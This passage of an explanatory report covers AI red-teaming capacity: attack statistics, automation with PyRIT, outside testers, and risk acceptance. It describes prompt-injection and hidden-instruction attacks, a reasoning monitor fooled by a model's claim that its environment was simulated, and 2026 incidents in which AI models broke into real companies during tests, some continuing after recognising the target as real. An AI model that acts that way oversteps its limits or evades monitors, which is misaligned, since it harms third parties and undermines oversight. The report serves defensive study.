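where σ is how much individuals' scores vary (the standard deviation) and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose scores vary by four flaws and the retailer would pay for a course that helped testers find two more. Each group would then need 63 people, or 189 in all. A trial with 15 people in two groups, as many as took part at Carnegie Mellon, could reliably detect only a difference of about six flaws.

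The researchers could also give half of each group twice as long for the task to see whether extra time helps untrained staff as much as the course does.

To learn whether staff work differently, the researchers would need to collect the threat models and test reports that participants write for their employers over the following months. They could measure whether systems become safer by having outside testers spend a fixed number of days attacking each employer's real AI system. This second test would need many more participants, and the researchers would have to assign whole organisations to the groups because trained staff talk to their colleagues. Employers would also have to let the researchers publish the results. Stevens and colleagues described some of New York City's defences and weaknesses only in general terms to protect the city.

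SANS and OffSec already have labs, examiners and a supply of trainees, so they could run the version with individual testers fairly cheaply. They would need to randomly assign applicants to start now or six months later, then test both groups just before the later course begins.

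## How much AI testing a security team can do

A conventional penetration test, in which testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission, usually produces findings that other people can repeat. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe such a finding in a Microsoft service that used AI to process video. The service ran an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, and an attacker could upload a malicious file that made the service send requests to internal systems. Engineers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. A tester could check the fix by uploading the same file again.

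Attacks on a model are harder to reproduce and explain. A hidden refund note that fails once may work five minutes later, because models usually pick each word partly at random. The tester therefore has to repeat an attack many times to learn how often it succeeds. Even when an attack succeeds, it may be unclear why that wording worked or which others would. Bullwinkel and colleagues make this point about harmful content, where people also disagree over what counts as harm. The retailer has the same problems except for that disagreement, since its payment tool either pays a refund or doesn't.

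For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of attack prompts. One described the job as searching through every possible combination of text, which nobody could finish. Several warned that a long list of prompts may be a few attacks with a word or two changed. A technique might work on one model and fail on another, or work once and then stop. Judging the answers is also slow, because a model can refuse in its first sentence and comply further down, or give bomb-making instructions that are made up. One interviewee had helped run a contest that produced more than two million chats, which would take one person about 19 working years to read at a minute each.

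Test results also go out of date. Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?* explains that after developers change an application's standing instructions, the red team has to repeat its exercises, because nobody can predict the effect of the change. With conventional software, engineers can more often tell which parts an update affects. Sometimes a new model makes the testers' methods obsolete. In SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, the team's founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, recalls that when the team got access to GPT-4, before ChatGPT came out in 2022, its tools, procedures and list of known failures no longer worked, and it had to start again.

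New attacks can make a test result out of date even if the system stays the same. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which Microsoft published after 12 months of red teaming agents, added seven categories of failure to a list from April 2025. One covers the use of text and images to mislead agents that work by looking at a screen. Some of the seven refine older categories, but a team that tested only against the 2025 list would have missed at least some of the failures added in 2026.

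### What 300 failed attempts can rule out

Suppose a tester sends the retailer's assistant 300 malicious emails and none of them obtains a refund. If each email has the same chance $p$ of working and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

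$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{300} = 1\%$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The same shortcut, three divided by the number of attempts, works for any long run of failures.

An attacker can keep going after the tester stops. At a success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.99.$$

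The tester's 300 failed attempts therefore don't rule out an assistant that a patient attacker would almost certainly beat, but they don't show that the assistant is that weak either. If the true success rate were 0.1% per attempt, all 300 attempts would fail about 74% of the time, and an attacker making 500 attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. To be similarly confident that the attacker's chance was no higher than 5%, the tester would need about 29,000 attempts without a success, which would take 12 weeks of work at one attempt a minute.

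These calculations assume that the system stays the same, that the tester notices every success, and that each attempt's outcome is independent of the others. The most doubtful assumption is that the tester's emails are as good as the attacker's.

Repeating the same few attacks breaks the assumption of independence. If the 300 emails were ten wordings sent 30 times each, and each wording works either every time or never, the tester has run only ten independent tests. The upper bound on the share of wordings that work is then 26%, compared with the 1% that the formula gives for 300 separate attempts.

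Adaptive attackers cause more trouble because they learn from each failure and change the wording, so their chances improve. They also reuse any wording that works. If one wording in a thousand succeeds every time, a tester who tries 300 at random will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can keep collecting refunds until somebody notices.

Assuming that attempts are independent can exaggerate the danger too. In the tests of Claude Opus 4.6 described earlier, a single attempt against the model's graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If each later attempt had independently had the same chance, the probability of at least one success would have reached 98% within 20 tries. The reported rate after 200 tries was 78.6%, presumably because some tasks were much harder to attack than others. A retailer can also limit attempts by blocking anyone who sends several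 suspicious emails, though a new email address costs an attacker almost nothing.

### What three testers can cover in a year

The figures in this example are invented. A company larger than the retailer has 20 AI systems and three people who test them full-time. Each tester works 44 weeks a year, and one test takes four person-weeks, including planning and the report. The team therefore has 3 × 44 = 132 person-weeks a year, enough for 33 tests, but testing every system each quarter would take 80 tests a year.

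| Schedule for 20 systems | Tests a year | Person-weeks | Testers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every system quarterly | 80 | 320 | 7.3 |
| Four riskiest quarterly, the rest once a year | 32 | 128 | 2.9 |
| The same, with a week to recheck repairs after each test | 32 | 160 | 3.6 |
| Every system once a year | 20 | 80 | 1.8 |

The size of the shortage depends heavily on the schedule, which managers choose. Three testers can barely complete the second schedule, and only if they don't have to check that repairs worked. The team could also shorten the tests. Running 80 tests a year would leave about eight working days of one person's time for each, which might be enough for a chatbot that only answers questions but seems too little for an agent that can make payments.

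Even quarterly testing may be too infrequent. If developers change a system's model, instructions or tools every month, the results of a quarterly test apply to the current version for only one month in three.

### How many systems get tested

Stephens, in *Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don’t*, reports a survey of 303 security leaders that HackerOne ran in January and February 2026. Of these, 94% said their organisations had added AI systems in the past year, and 66% said most of their AI systems undergo formal security testing. HackerOne sells such testing, and Stephens runs a security consultancy and a marketing agency for security companies, so both benefit if readers conclude that testing has fallen behind.

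The two percentages measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the share of untested systems. "Most" could mean anything from 51% to all of them. If every organisation had the same number of systems, the share tested could range from about 33% to 83%. It would be about 33% if two-thirds of organisations tested barely half their systems and the others tested none, and 83% if two-thirds tested everything and the others tested half.

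Neither figure shows how thorough the tests were, or whether anyone repeated them after the last change. The seven methods that Stephens groups together as testing range from red teaming to scans for known weaknesses, and even include monitoring. The leaders could also count only the systems they knew about, and just 55% said they fully track the AI that staff use without approval, so the 66% probably overstates coverage. It also doesn't separate untested systems that are waiting for a tester from those that nobody has asked to have tested.

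### Microsoft's red team

Few organisations have as much experience of this work as Microsoft. Its red team completed more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products between 2021 and October 2024. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* gives a figure of more than 100 operations for 2025 alone. If "operation" means the same thing in both documents, the pace rose from about 20 a year to more than 100.

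The number of products has grown as well. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft carried out pre-release reviews of nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features. That is roughly 25 reviews for every red-team operation, though the reviews are a different kind of check and cover a different 12 months, and many of the features presumably carried little risk. Microsoft's counts come without a headcount, so they can't be used to check the guess of four weeks per test.

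The team must therefore choose what to test. Kumar writes in SC Media that the team has tested every flagship version of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and every flagship OpenAI model available to customers through Microsoft's cloud. Within each operation, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the possible harm and working backwards to the routes an attacker could take. The retailer's tester would start with a wrongly paid refund and trace how an outsider's text could cause it, instead of working through a general catalogue of attacks.

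A security team that knows what a model can do can skip some tests. Larger models can often read base64, a way of encoding text as a string of letters and digits, so an attacker can hide instructions in it. Testing this on a small model that can't read base64 would probably waste time. The model's use matters too, since it can do more harm when summarising patients' records than when helping someone write a story.

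Bullwinkel and colleagues also favour simple attacks on whole systems, because real attackers are more likely to use them than methods that need heavy computation and full access to the model. In one operation, testers wrote all their prompts by hand. They used a language that is scarce in training data to get the system to reveal its internal functions, then hid instructions that made it write a script to run those functions, and used the script to extract private data. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, only 24% of the products tested were models, and the rest were applications, plugins and copilots. This team therefore doesn't seem to ignore everything around the model, which is a complaint made about AI red teams.

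Much of the human work is slow. To check an image generator for gender bias, testers asked for scenes with "a secretary" and "a boss", produced 50 images for each prompt and labelled the people's genders themselves. Others posed as users in distress in long conversations with a chatbot. The team is writing guidelines for such tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. Kumar says in SC Media that the team includes specialists in neuroscience, bioweapons and social psychology, and that its members speak 17 languages.

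Even this range was too narrow. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* said no single internal team could fully supply the expertise needed to find many of the most serious failures. The company announced gifts to 18 university laboratories and a network of outside specialists who can join its tests. The gifts support independent research, so only the network directly adds testing capacity. The retailer has little use for a bioweapons expert, because its assistant mainly puts refunds and customer data at risk. The specialist knowledge its tests need most may be how refunds work, which its own staff already know.

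Nearly all of this evidence comes from Microsoft or members of its red team, who have reason to present the work as effective. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how often attackers later found serious flaws in products the team had examined, which would measure its success better than the number of operations.

### Testers who cannot stop a release

Smaller teams may have time to test but little say over what happens afterward. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming in China, including company employees, contractors and university researchers. Eleven described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four, who may be among the eleven, described testing just before public release. Fixing a serious problem at that stage can require an expensive redesign and delay the launch.

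One contractor said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the testers should let the defending team win because it would save trouble later. Another contractor's team was testing weather-forecasting software and generated fake disaster warnings, which the leaders at first thought might work as social-media promotion. The testers also paused the sensors that fed the AI system. The defenders could not repair the flaw because it was in the system's architecture, and the leaders angrily ordered the attacks to stop.

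In other cases, managers limited the tests from the start. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. A tester at a social-media company said his team's discussions never went beyond its assigned keywords, so hiring another tester there would mean checking more keywords. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst.

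The teams were mostly small. Thirteen interviewees gave a team size, ranging from 4 to 50 people, with a median of 10. The figure of 50 may cover a wider department, because the tester who gave it also said his team had four members. One team was made up entirely of part-time interns. In a government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system. Some testers also had to work out how to fix the flaws they found, which left less time for attacks. At Microsoft, product teams make the fixes.

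Ren and colleagues recruited interviewees through social networks and personal contacts, and more than half had under a year's experience. Most of their work concerned harmful content, and some of it reflects Chinese rules on what a chatbot may say. The study therefore can't show how often leaders stop or weaken security tests. But pressure to launch is probably not unique to China, since Ali and colleagues, cited in the study, found that it also hinders responsible AI work. The interviews also suggest that some organisations would gain more from starting tests earlier and acting on the results than from hiring more testers.

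The other interview study provides much less evidence about authority, because few of its interviewees would have had a release to delay. Of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 15 were PhD students and only three came from industry, and the researchers excluded work centred on security exploits. None of the 22 had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science, which suggests that a shortage of expertise affects research as well as companies. All but three studied only single exchanges with a model. Such tests would miss attacks that build up over several messages, which take longer to test.

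### Whether anyone fixes what testers find

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that organisations should record each finding, rank it by risk, fix the weakness and check that the fix has caused no new problem. The paper warns that without those steps, red teaming is done only for show. It doesn't call for organisations to address every risk testers identify, so a low fix rate could reflect sensible priorities or neglect.

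Neither Bullwinkel and colleagues nor Stephens gives the share of findings that were fixed, so it is hard to judge what extra testing would achieve. If the retailer's developers already have a dozen serious findings waiting for repair, a second tester would mainly add to the backlog. But more testing should make the assistant safer if the developers fix the problems in each report within a week.

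It can also be hard to tell whether a fix to an AI system has worked. Suppose a hidden refund note succeeds 15% of the time. The developers rewrite the assistant's instructions, and the tester sends the same note 20 more times without success. The 95% upper bound on the note's success rate is still 14%, so the new instructions may have barely helped. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 attempts without a success, and an attacker could still reword the note. If the developers instead make the payment software refuse any refund larger than the order, the tester can check that rule in a few minutes, much as with the malicious video file.

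## Whether automation and outside testers can fill the gap

A program can quickly send the same refund note 300 times, which would be tedious for a person. A company with too few testers can automate this repetitive work, hire an outside firm, or do both. Someone inside the company still has to know which outcomes would hurt it and whether the testing was any good.

### How automated red teaming works

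Microsoft's PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool) automates red teaming in a loop. It generates an attack, sends it to the system, scores the response and uses the result to write a better attack. The retailer's tester would point it at a copy of the email assistant, with made-up customers and a payment tool that records refund requests but doesn't pay them.

| Step | What PyRIT does | What a person decides |
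|---|---|---|
| Define a forbidden outcome | Stores the goal | Which outcome would hurt the retailer, such as a refund its policy forbids |
| Generate attempts | Adapts example attacks or has a model write new ones | Which entry points to cover, including PDFs and delivery notes |
| Run the target | Sends each attempt and records the response | Whether the copy matches the live assistant |
| Score the response | Applies a fixed rule or asks another model whether the attack worked | What counts as success, and how often the scorer may be wrong |
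| Revise | Gives the attacking model the failed attempt and the response, so that it can try again | When to stop |
| Confirm the results | Keeps the full record | Whether a success is real, how serious it is and what to fix |

An automated program might make the 24,000 attempts in a night or two, compared with ten working weeks for one tester. At an assumed 2p per attempt, the model fees would be £480.

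But the program checks only for the outcome the tester chose. If the goal is an unauthorised refund and an email instead makes the assistant send one customer's address to another, the program records a failed attack. A tester with a poor threat model can therefore run a great many attempts and still miss the worst problem.

The tester also has to check the scorer. Most attacks fail, so even a fairly accurate scorer raises more false alarms than true ones. Suppose 10,000 attempts include 50 real successes, and the scorer catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the failures. It flags 45 real successes and 199 false ones, so the share of flagged attempts that are real is

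$$\frac{45}{45 + 199} \approx 18\%.$$

Checking all 244 attempts at two minutes each takes a full working day. Another five real successes remain among the 9,756 attempts nobody checks. The retailer can avoid most of this trouble by scoring what the assistant did instead of what it wrote, since the payment tool's log shows every refund request.

Other forbidden outcomes leave no such log. Some developers train a model specifically to attack, as OpenAI has done to test its own browser. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a small model trained to pursue any goal a tester describes in ordinary language. For goals like those in its training, another model judged whether the attacks had worked. For unfamiliar goals, the researchers used detectors from garak, a free tool that scans language models for weaknesses. They would have preferred human judges, but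 only specialists could have told whether some responses were really harmful.

Automation can also produce more findings than people can handle. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this happening with the exercises the company uses to train its models. Automated monitors flagged faulty exercises, and a person had to judge each flag. By spring 2026, faults were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them. Some reviewers dismissed real faults as false alarms, so flawed exercises stayed in training longer than they should have. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to the exercises for about a month, flagged more than 10% of those in use and reinstated them only after repairs. These faults were in training material rather than a product under attack, but a lone tester with 244 flagged emails would also be tempted to dismiss some without checking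 them carefully.

Judging severity requires facts that PyRIT doesn't have. An attack that wins a £5 refund once in 2,000 tries matters little if the payment software enforces a daily total, but much more if a developer has connected the assistant through the finance account with no limit. Someone also has to choose the repair. PyRIT can rerun all the old attacks within hours to see whether a new filter blocks them, but developers who see more attacks blocked may keep filtering particular wordings when they should remove a permission.

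### What people and programs each miss

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared manual and automated attacks on the same set of challenges. Automated attacks succeeded more often on most of them, generally where the task required systematic searching or pattern matching. People sometimes did better where a challenge required creative reasoning or a new approach. The data came from users' sessions, and if users chose whether to automate, part of automation's lead may be due to more skilled attackers choosing it.

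*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which used both human and automated attackers to evaluate defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, gives other reasons why such comparisons are difficult. Open contests attract beginners as well as experts, and some entrants submit much the same attack repeatedly, so the average entrant is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker can do. The success rates from the 464-entrant contest described earlier have the same limitation, because they are averages over everyone's attempts.

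Programs also make many more attempts than people do, and each attempt costs much less. The invented figures below show how the choice of measure can change whether programs or people do better.

| | Program | Human tester |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 200 |
| Successes | 20 | 4 |
| Success rate | 0.2% | 2% |
| Total cost | £200 | £800 |
| Cost per success | £10 | £200 |
| Separate weaknesses found | 1 | 4 |
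| Cost per weakness | £200 | £200 |

The person's success rate is ten times the program's, but each success costs one-twentieth as much with the program, and the two tie on cost per weakness. Cost per weakness is the most useful measure for the retailer, which has to fix the weaknesses and gains little from 20 examples of the same one. A fair comparison would also weigh how serious each weakness was.

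Human testers miss some attacks because they would never think to write them. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that programs with access to a model's internals can find unnatural but highly effective inputs. A retailer that rents its model has no such access and would have to rely on the supplier for those tests. The paper also cites earlier research in which human-style jailbreaks worked less well on more capable models. If that trend continues, people testing by hand may find fewer successful attacks with each new generation of models.

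All three papers date from 2025, and the models that generate attacks have improved greatly since then. In the tests at Anthropic described below, models worked alone for 10 to 34 hours, and one found an elaborate route into a company that neither it nor its testers had set out to attack. These models were attacking ordinary computer systems, so the results don't show how well they would red-team an AI assistant, but the results do make it harder to argue that people will stay better than models at devising inventive attacks.

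### What outside testers sell

The retailer may prefer to hire a firm that already has the tools and the people. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (July 2026) was the first UK survey of such firms. An earlier government study had identified 111 providers of AI security, up from 66 the year before. Pye Tait Consulting, which ran the new survey, contacted 127 possible providers and got answers from 50 between November 2025 and January 2026. About a third of the 50 had fewer than ten employees, and 30% had at least 250. DSIT does not treat the sample as statistically representative.

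Penetration testing was among the three most common services in every theme of the UK's AI security code, from design to disposal. Threat modelling was also common, though less consistently, and some firms sold training, governance advice or consultancy. Coverage was best for secure design and development, while services for AI systems at the end of their lives were more limited or experimental. AI security services also tended to be less standardised than those for ordinary software, so two quotes for "penetration testing" may not be comparable. One firm might spend a week attacking the retailer's assistant, while another might run a routine test of the web server that hosts it.

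Of the sellers who answered, 92% had heard of the UK code and 86% had heard of the ETSI standard based on it. About half referred to the documents when they created or sold services, but fewer than half claimed detailed knowledge of either. The awareness question named the documents, which usually gets more yeses than having people name them from memory. Firms that agree to answer a government survey about security are also more likely to follow government guidance.

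A firm's awareness of the ETSI standard is weak evidence that it tests well, because the standard sets no minimum depth for a test. Pye Tait checked firms' answers against company records and the firms' websites, but neither source shows whether a firm finds flaws. The retailer would learn more by planting five flaws in its test copy and paying two firms to look for them.

The survey also gives some reason to doubt that a shortage of testers is the main limit on testing in Britain. When DSIT asked what would encourage AI security providers to expand their services, 70% chose more client demand and 51% chose legislation. About half of providers said interest was low because clients thought their existing security was good enough or underestimated the likelihood or impact of a breach. Sellers want more customers anyway, but firms that were turning work away would have less reason to ask for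 them.

A shared standard for AI security testing would make it easier for organisations to buy good tests. Gekker and colleagues drew on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank possible projects in AI security. Specifications for top-tier red teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness, behind an open library of tools and guidance. They would set out rigorous methods for testing AI systems and the surrounding infrastructure against the kinds of attackers those systems face. The project didn't make the top ten for importance, so the experts apparently saw it more as good value than as urgent.

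The ranking shows what these people expect to be good value, but nobody has measured the benefits. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming. Irregular was also the outside tester in a series of incidents in 2026, which are a good reason for tighter specifications regardless of who profits from them.

### A test environment with an open connection

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise with a fictional target. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to released versions, as is standard in such tests. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but the test environment was connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world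 incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had already named Irregular as the partner and attributed the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Over four runs, a Claude model attacked the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, a model published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company that scans such packages for malware. The model used credentials stolen from that company to get further into its systems.

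Other developers had similar incidents in Irregular's tests. Meta's model exploited a vulnerability in an outside company's service, which Irregular's spokesperson called the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" in Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini stopped each time it became clear that the company was real. An OpenAI model also reached a real website with the same name as its target, according to The Record. This incident was separate from the Hugging Face break-in described earlier.

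### Who could have noticed

Irregular's engineers normally check that a fictional company name doesn't belong to anyone, but they missed a little-known domain. Staff at Irregular or Anthropic could have checked whether the test machines could reach the internet. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Neither of the two victim organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had detected the activity.

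Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and identified three incidents by the next day. A fourth, from January, was discovered only in August because the first search had missed a set of records. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. At one minute per record, a person would have needed more than 80 working years to review them. This wider search found no other incidents as serious as the four.

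Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why reading logs was not enough. Incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity even without an incident. Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a reviewer who read 300 complete logs would have had only about a 3% chance of seeing an incident.

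The open connection itself would have been much easier to find, because it was part of the environment and presumably there in every run. An engineer could have found it in a minute by trying to load a public web page. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calls blocking internet access a matter of "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

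It is less clear why nobody ran that check. According to Anthropic, neither company knew about the misconfiguration. But a source told Sabin that Irregular and the AI developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so their expectations could differ about tests that typically use the internet. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers have it. Each side could easily have assumed that the other had settled the matter.

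These specialists worked for some of the best-funded companies in the world, so a simple lack of knowledge or money is an unlikely explanation. The short turnaround may have contributed. Anthropic blames its decision to rely largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. That fits the view that a system shouldn't depend on people never making a mistake.

The models' written reasoning also contained warning signs that a live monitor could have reported. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but continued because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped after working out that its target was real, but it continued the attack in most of Anthropic's later reruns. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September, it had concluded that the models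 had also been reckless and biased in how they read the evidence, though it still believed that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

Anthropic then tested whether its newer monitors would have caught them. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. Monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the malicious package, because the reasoning contained the claim that the environment was simulated and the monitor treated that claim as true. An automated red team in which one model scores another could fail in the same way.

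### What changed afterwards

Irregular disabled the faulty exercise, expanded its manual review of what models do in tests and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It now wants to recheck fictional names before each run, since someone can register a matching domain at any time. Semafor's source said Irregular had cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that AI developers and security firms are reconsidering how they run such tests.

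Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. By default, the environment must have no internet access, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape first, under close supervision. They should confirm that the exercise is solvable, because a model that cannot reach its target tends to look for other routes. A live monitor should alert a person and end any run that goes out of bounds. Prompts must now state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements that there is no connection, because an instruction still applies if the configuration is wrong.

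Irregular told all four developers about the shared fault in late July, but they publicly disclosed their incidents separately over seven weeks, with Google last (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues had ranked better sharing of incident reports second in importance among all the projects they considered.

Anthropic also gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, at least eight weeks to investigate, with access to test records and permission for staff to share confidential information. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported in October that METR's researchers had received the same access to internal systems as employees. METR does not seem to have published its findings by early December.

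The retailer could make the same kind of mistake if it hires a tester but leaves the test copy connected to its real payment tool. Before the attacks begin, an employee can have the copy issue a one-penny refund and check that no money leaves the bank account. The contract should also name who will watch the logs during the test.

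## How leaders accept remaining risk, and what they know when they do

Once testing ends, someone at the retailer has to decide whether to release the email assistant with its remaining weaknesses. In *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) list four ways to respond to a security risk. The retailer can accept it, transfer part of it (by buying insurance, for example), mitigate it with controls, or avoid it by dropping the activity that causes it. Acceptance is for risks within the organisation's tolerance, the amount of loss or disruption its senior leaders have said they will put up with.

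NIST's *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) says that ignoring a risk is not a separate response, because doing nothing means passively accepting it. It adds that many incidents became notorious because senior leaders did not know that managers below them were accepting serious risks.

### What a sound acceptance records

NIST illustrates risk acceptance with a computer in a company's reception area. The chance of theft is 75% and the computer is worth $2,000, so the expected loss is $1,500. The owner checks that the computer holds no confidential data, accepts the risk and records the decision in a signed memo. The decision is sound even though theft is likely, because the owner knows the most the company can lose.

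The retailer's risk is harder to describe. Suppose its main worry is an email with a hidden instruction that makes the assistant send other customers' records to a stranger. The table uses invented figures to show how the retailer might record its acceptance of this risk, and the shortcuts it might be tempted to take.

| Step | Entry for the email assistant | Tempting shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the risk | A stranger's email makes the assistant send out other customers' records | "AI risk" |
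| Estimate the likelihood | About 100 attempts a year; success rate somewhere between 0% and 6%, based on 50 failed test attacks | "Low" |
| Estimate the loss | £250,000 per success, including the investigation, compensation and lost customers | The cost of repairing the software |
| Apply controls and estimate again | The filter now opens PDFs; a tester has checked that it catches hidden text | Assuming that the filter works because it is switched on |
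| Name the risk owner | The head of customer service, whose budget gains from the assistant and would bear the loss | The CISO, by default |
| Record the reasons | The assistant saves £600,000 a year in staff time | "Business need" |
| Add compensating controls | An alarm sounds when a reply contains more than one customer's address | None |
| Set an expiry date | Six months after release | None |
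| Set triggers for an earlier review | A new model, a new tool, a successful attack, or far more attempts than expected | Waiting for the annual review |

Under NIST's definition, the risk owner also bears the loss if things go wrong, and doesn't have to be the one running the system. A cloud company may host an application while the risk belongs to the business unit whose data the application processes. At the retailer, the supplier hosts the model and the security team maintains the filter, but the head of customer service can best weigh the savings against the danger.

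The loss estimate should also include secondary losses, such as customers who go elsewhere. Quinn and colleagues warn that leaving these out makes a risk look smaller than it is and can lead an organisation to choose the wrong response.

US federal agencies follow a similar procedure when they authorise a computer system. According to NIST wording reproduced in Tenable's *Security Authorization*, a senior official who oversees the system's budget or is responsible for the work it supports must explicitly accept the risk. Certain events trigger a review under NIST's answers to common questions about the procedure. An authorisation for controls shared by several systems has either an end date or a fixed interval between reviews, according to study notes on ioctopus.online. These limits matter even more for an AI assistant, because the supplier can replace the model without any decision by the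 retailer.

A risk's owner does not always have the authority to accept it. NIST gives the example of a manager who decides that keeping customers' pharmaceutical records on an unencrypted laptop is a low risk, although privacy regulations forbid storing them that way. The retailer's customer records also fall under data protection law, so the head of customer service cannot justify weak protection just by showing that it saves money.

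### What 50 failed attacks tell a risk owner

Quinn and colleagues calculate exposure by multiplying the loss by the probability that it happens. For repeated attacks, the expected annual loss is the number of attempts, times the success rate, times the loss per success. If 1% of attempts succeed, the retailer's figure is

$$100 \times 0.01 \times £250{,}000 = £250{,}000.$$

This is an average, and losses in any one year could be very different. If the attempts are independent, the retailer has a 37% chance of losing nothing and a 26% chance of losing at least £500,000. Quinn and colleagues recommend showing leaders the probabilities of different losses, and give the example of an organisation with a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more in a year.

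The bigger problem is the 1%. Suppose it was someone's guess, and the only evidence is 50 test attacks that all failed. By the upper-bound rule for failed attempts, the true success rate could still be about 6%, and the expected loss would then be

$$100 \times 0.06 \times £250{,}000 = £1{,}500{,}000.$$

If 1% of attacks on an assistant succeed, it will still pass a 50-attack test about 60% of the time. A risk owner who reads "50 attacks, no successes" may well conclude from too little evidence that the assistant is safe. If the owner signs a memo that puts the expected loss at £250,000, the retailer may have accepted a risk six times as large without anyone deciding to.

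The 6% is the top of the plausible range, so the owner shouldn't treat it as the best estimate either. Someone who assumed before the tests that every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely would now expect a rate of about 1.9%, or a loss of about £480,000 a year. That assumption is debatable too, since attacks on leading models in the 2025 contest succeeded at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. The memo should therefore give a range and the number of tests behind it.

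In one of NIST's examples, a company estimates a 10% chance that a natural disaster will cut its communications, with a loss of $1.5 million, and plans to buy insurance for $150,000 a year. A manager asks what else the company could do and whether the 10% is reliable. If it were a guess and a simulation produced a higher figure, the risk might no longer be acceptable. Several experts review the estimate and find it reasonable, and the company decides to bury its cables for $250,000 instead. For an AI system, the equivalent question is how many attacks the testers tried and how varied those attacks were.

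### What refusing the risk would cost

A retailer that refused all residual risk could not let a language model act on strangers' emails, because testing cannot show that attacks never succeed. It would lose the £600,000 a year that the assistant saves and still face some risk, since the employees answering the emails instead could fall for a fraudulent one. Quinn and colleagues tell organisations to count the lost opportunity as a cost of avoiding a risk.

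With these figures, the assistant pays for itself as long as the success rate is below

$$\frac{£600{,}000}{100 \times £250{,}000} = 2.4\%.$$

Fifty failed attacks are too few to rule out a higher rate than that, but about 125 would be enough. At one attack a minute, the tester could run the other 75 in an hour and a quarter. This calculation assumes that the test emails are as good as a real attacker's, which is doubtful, but the owner would at least learn that a little more testing could change the decision.

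The owner could also make the decision depend less on the success rate. Suppose the lookup tool returned only the records of the customer who sent the email, and this cut the loss from a successful attack to £5,000. Even at a 6% success rate, the expected loss would be £30,000 a year. The owner could then reasonably accept the risk after only 50 tests.

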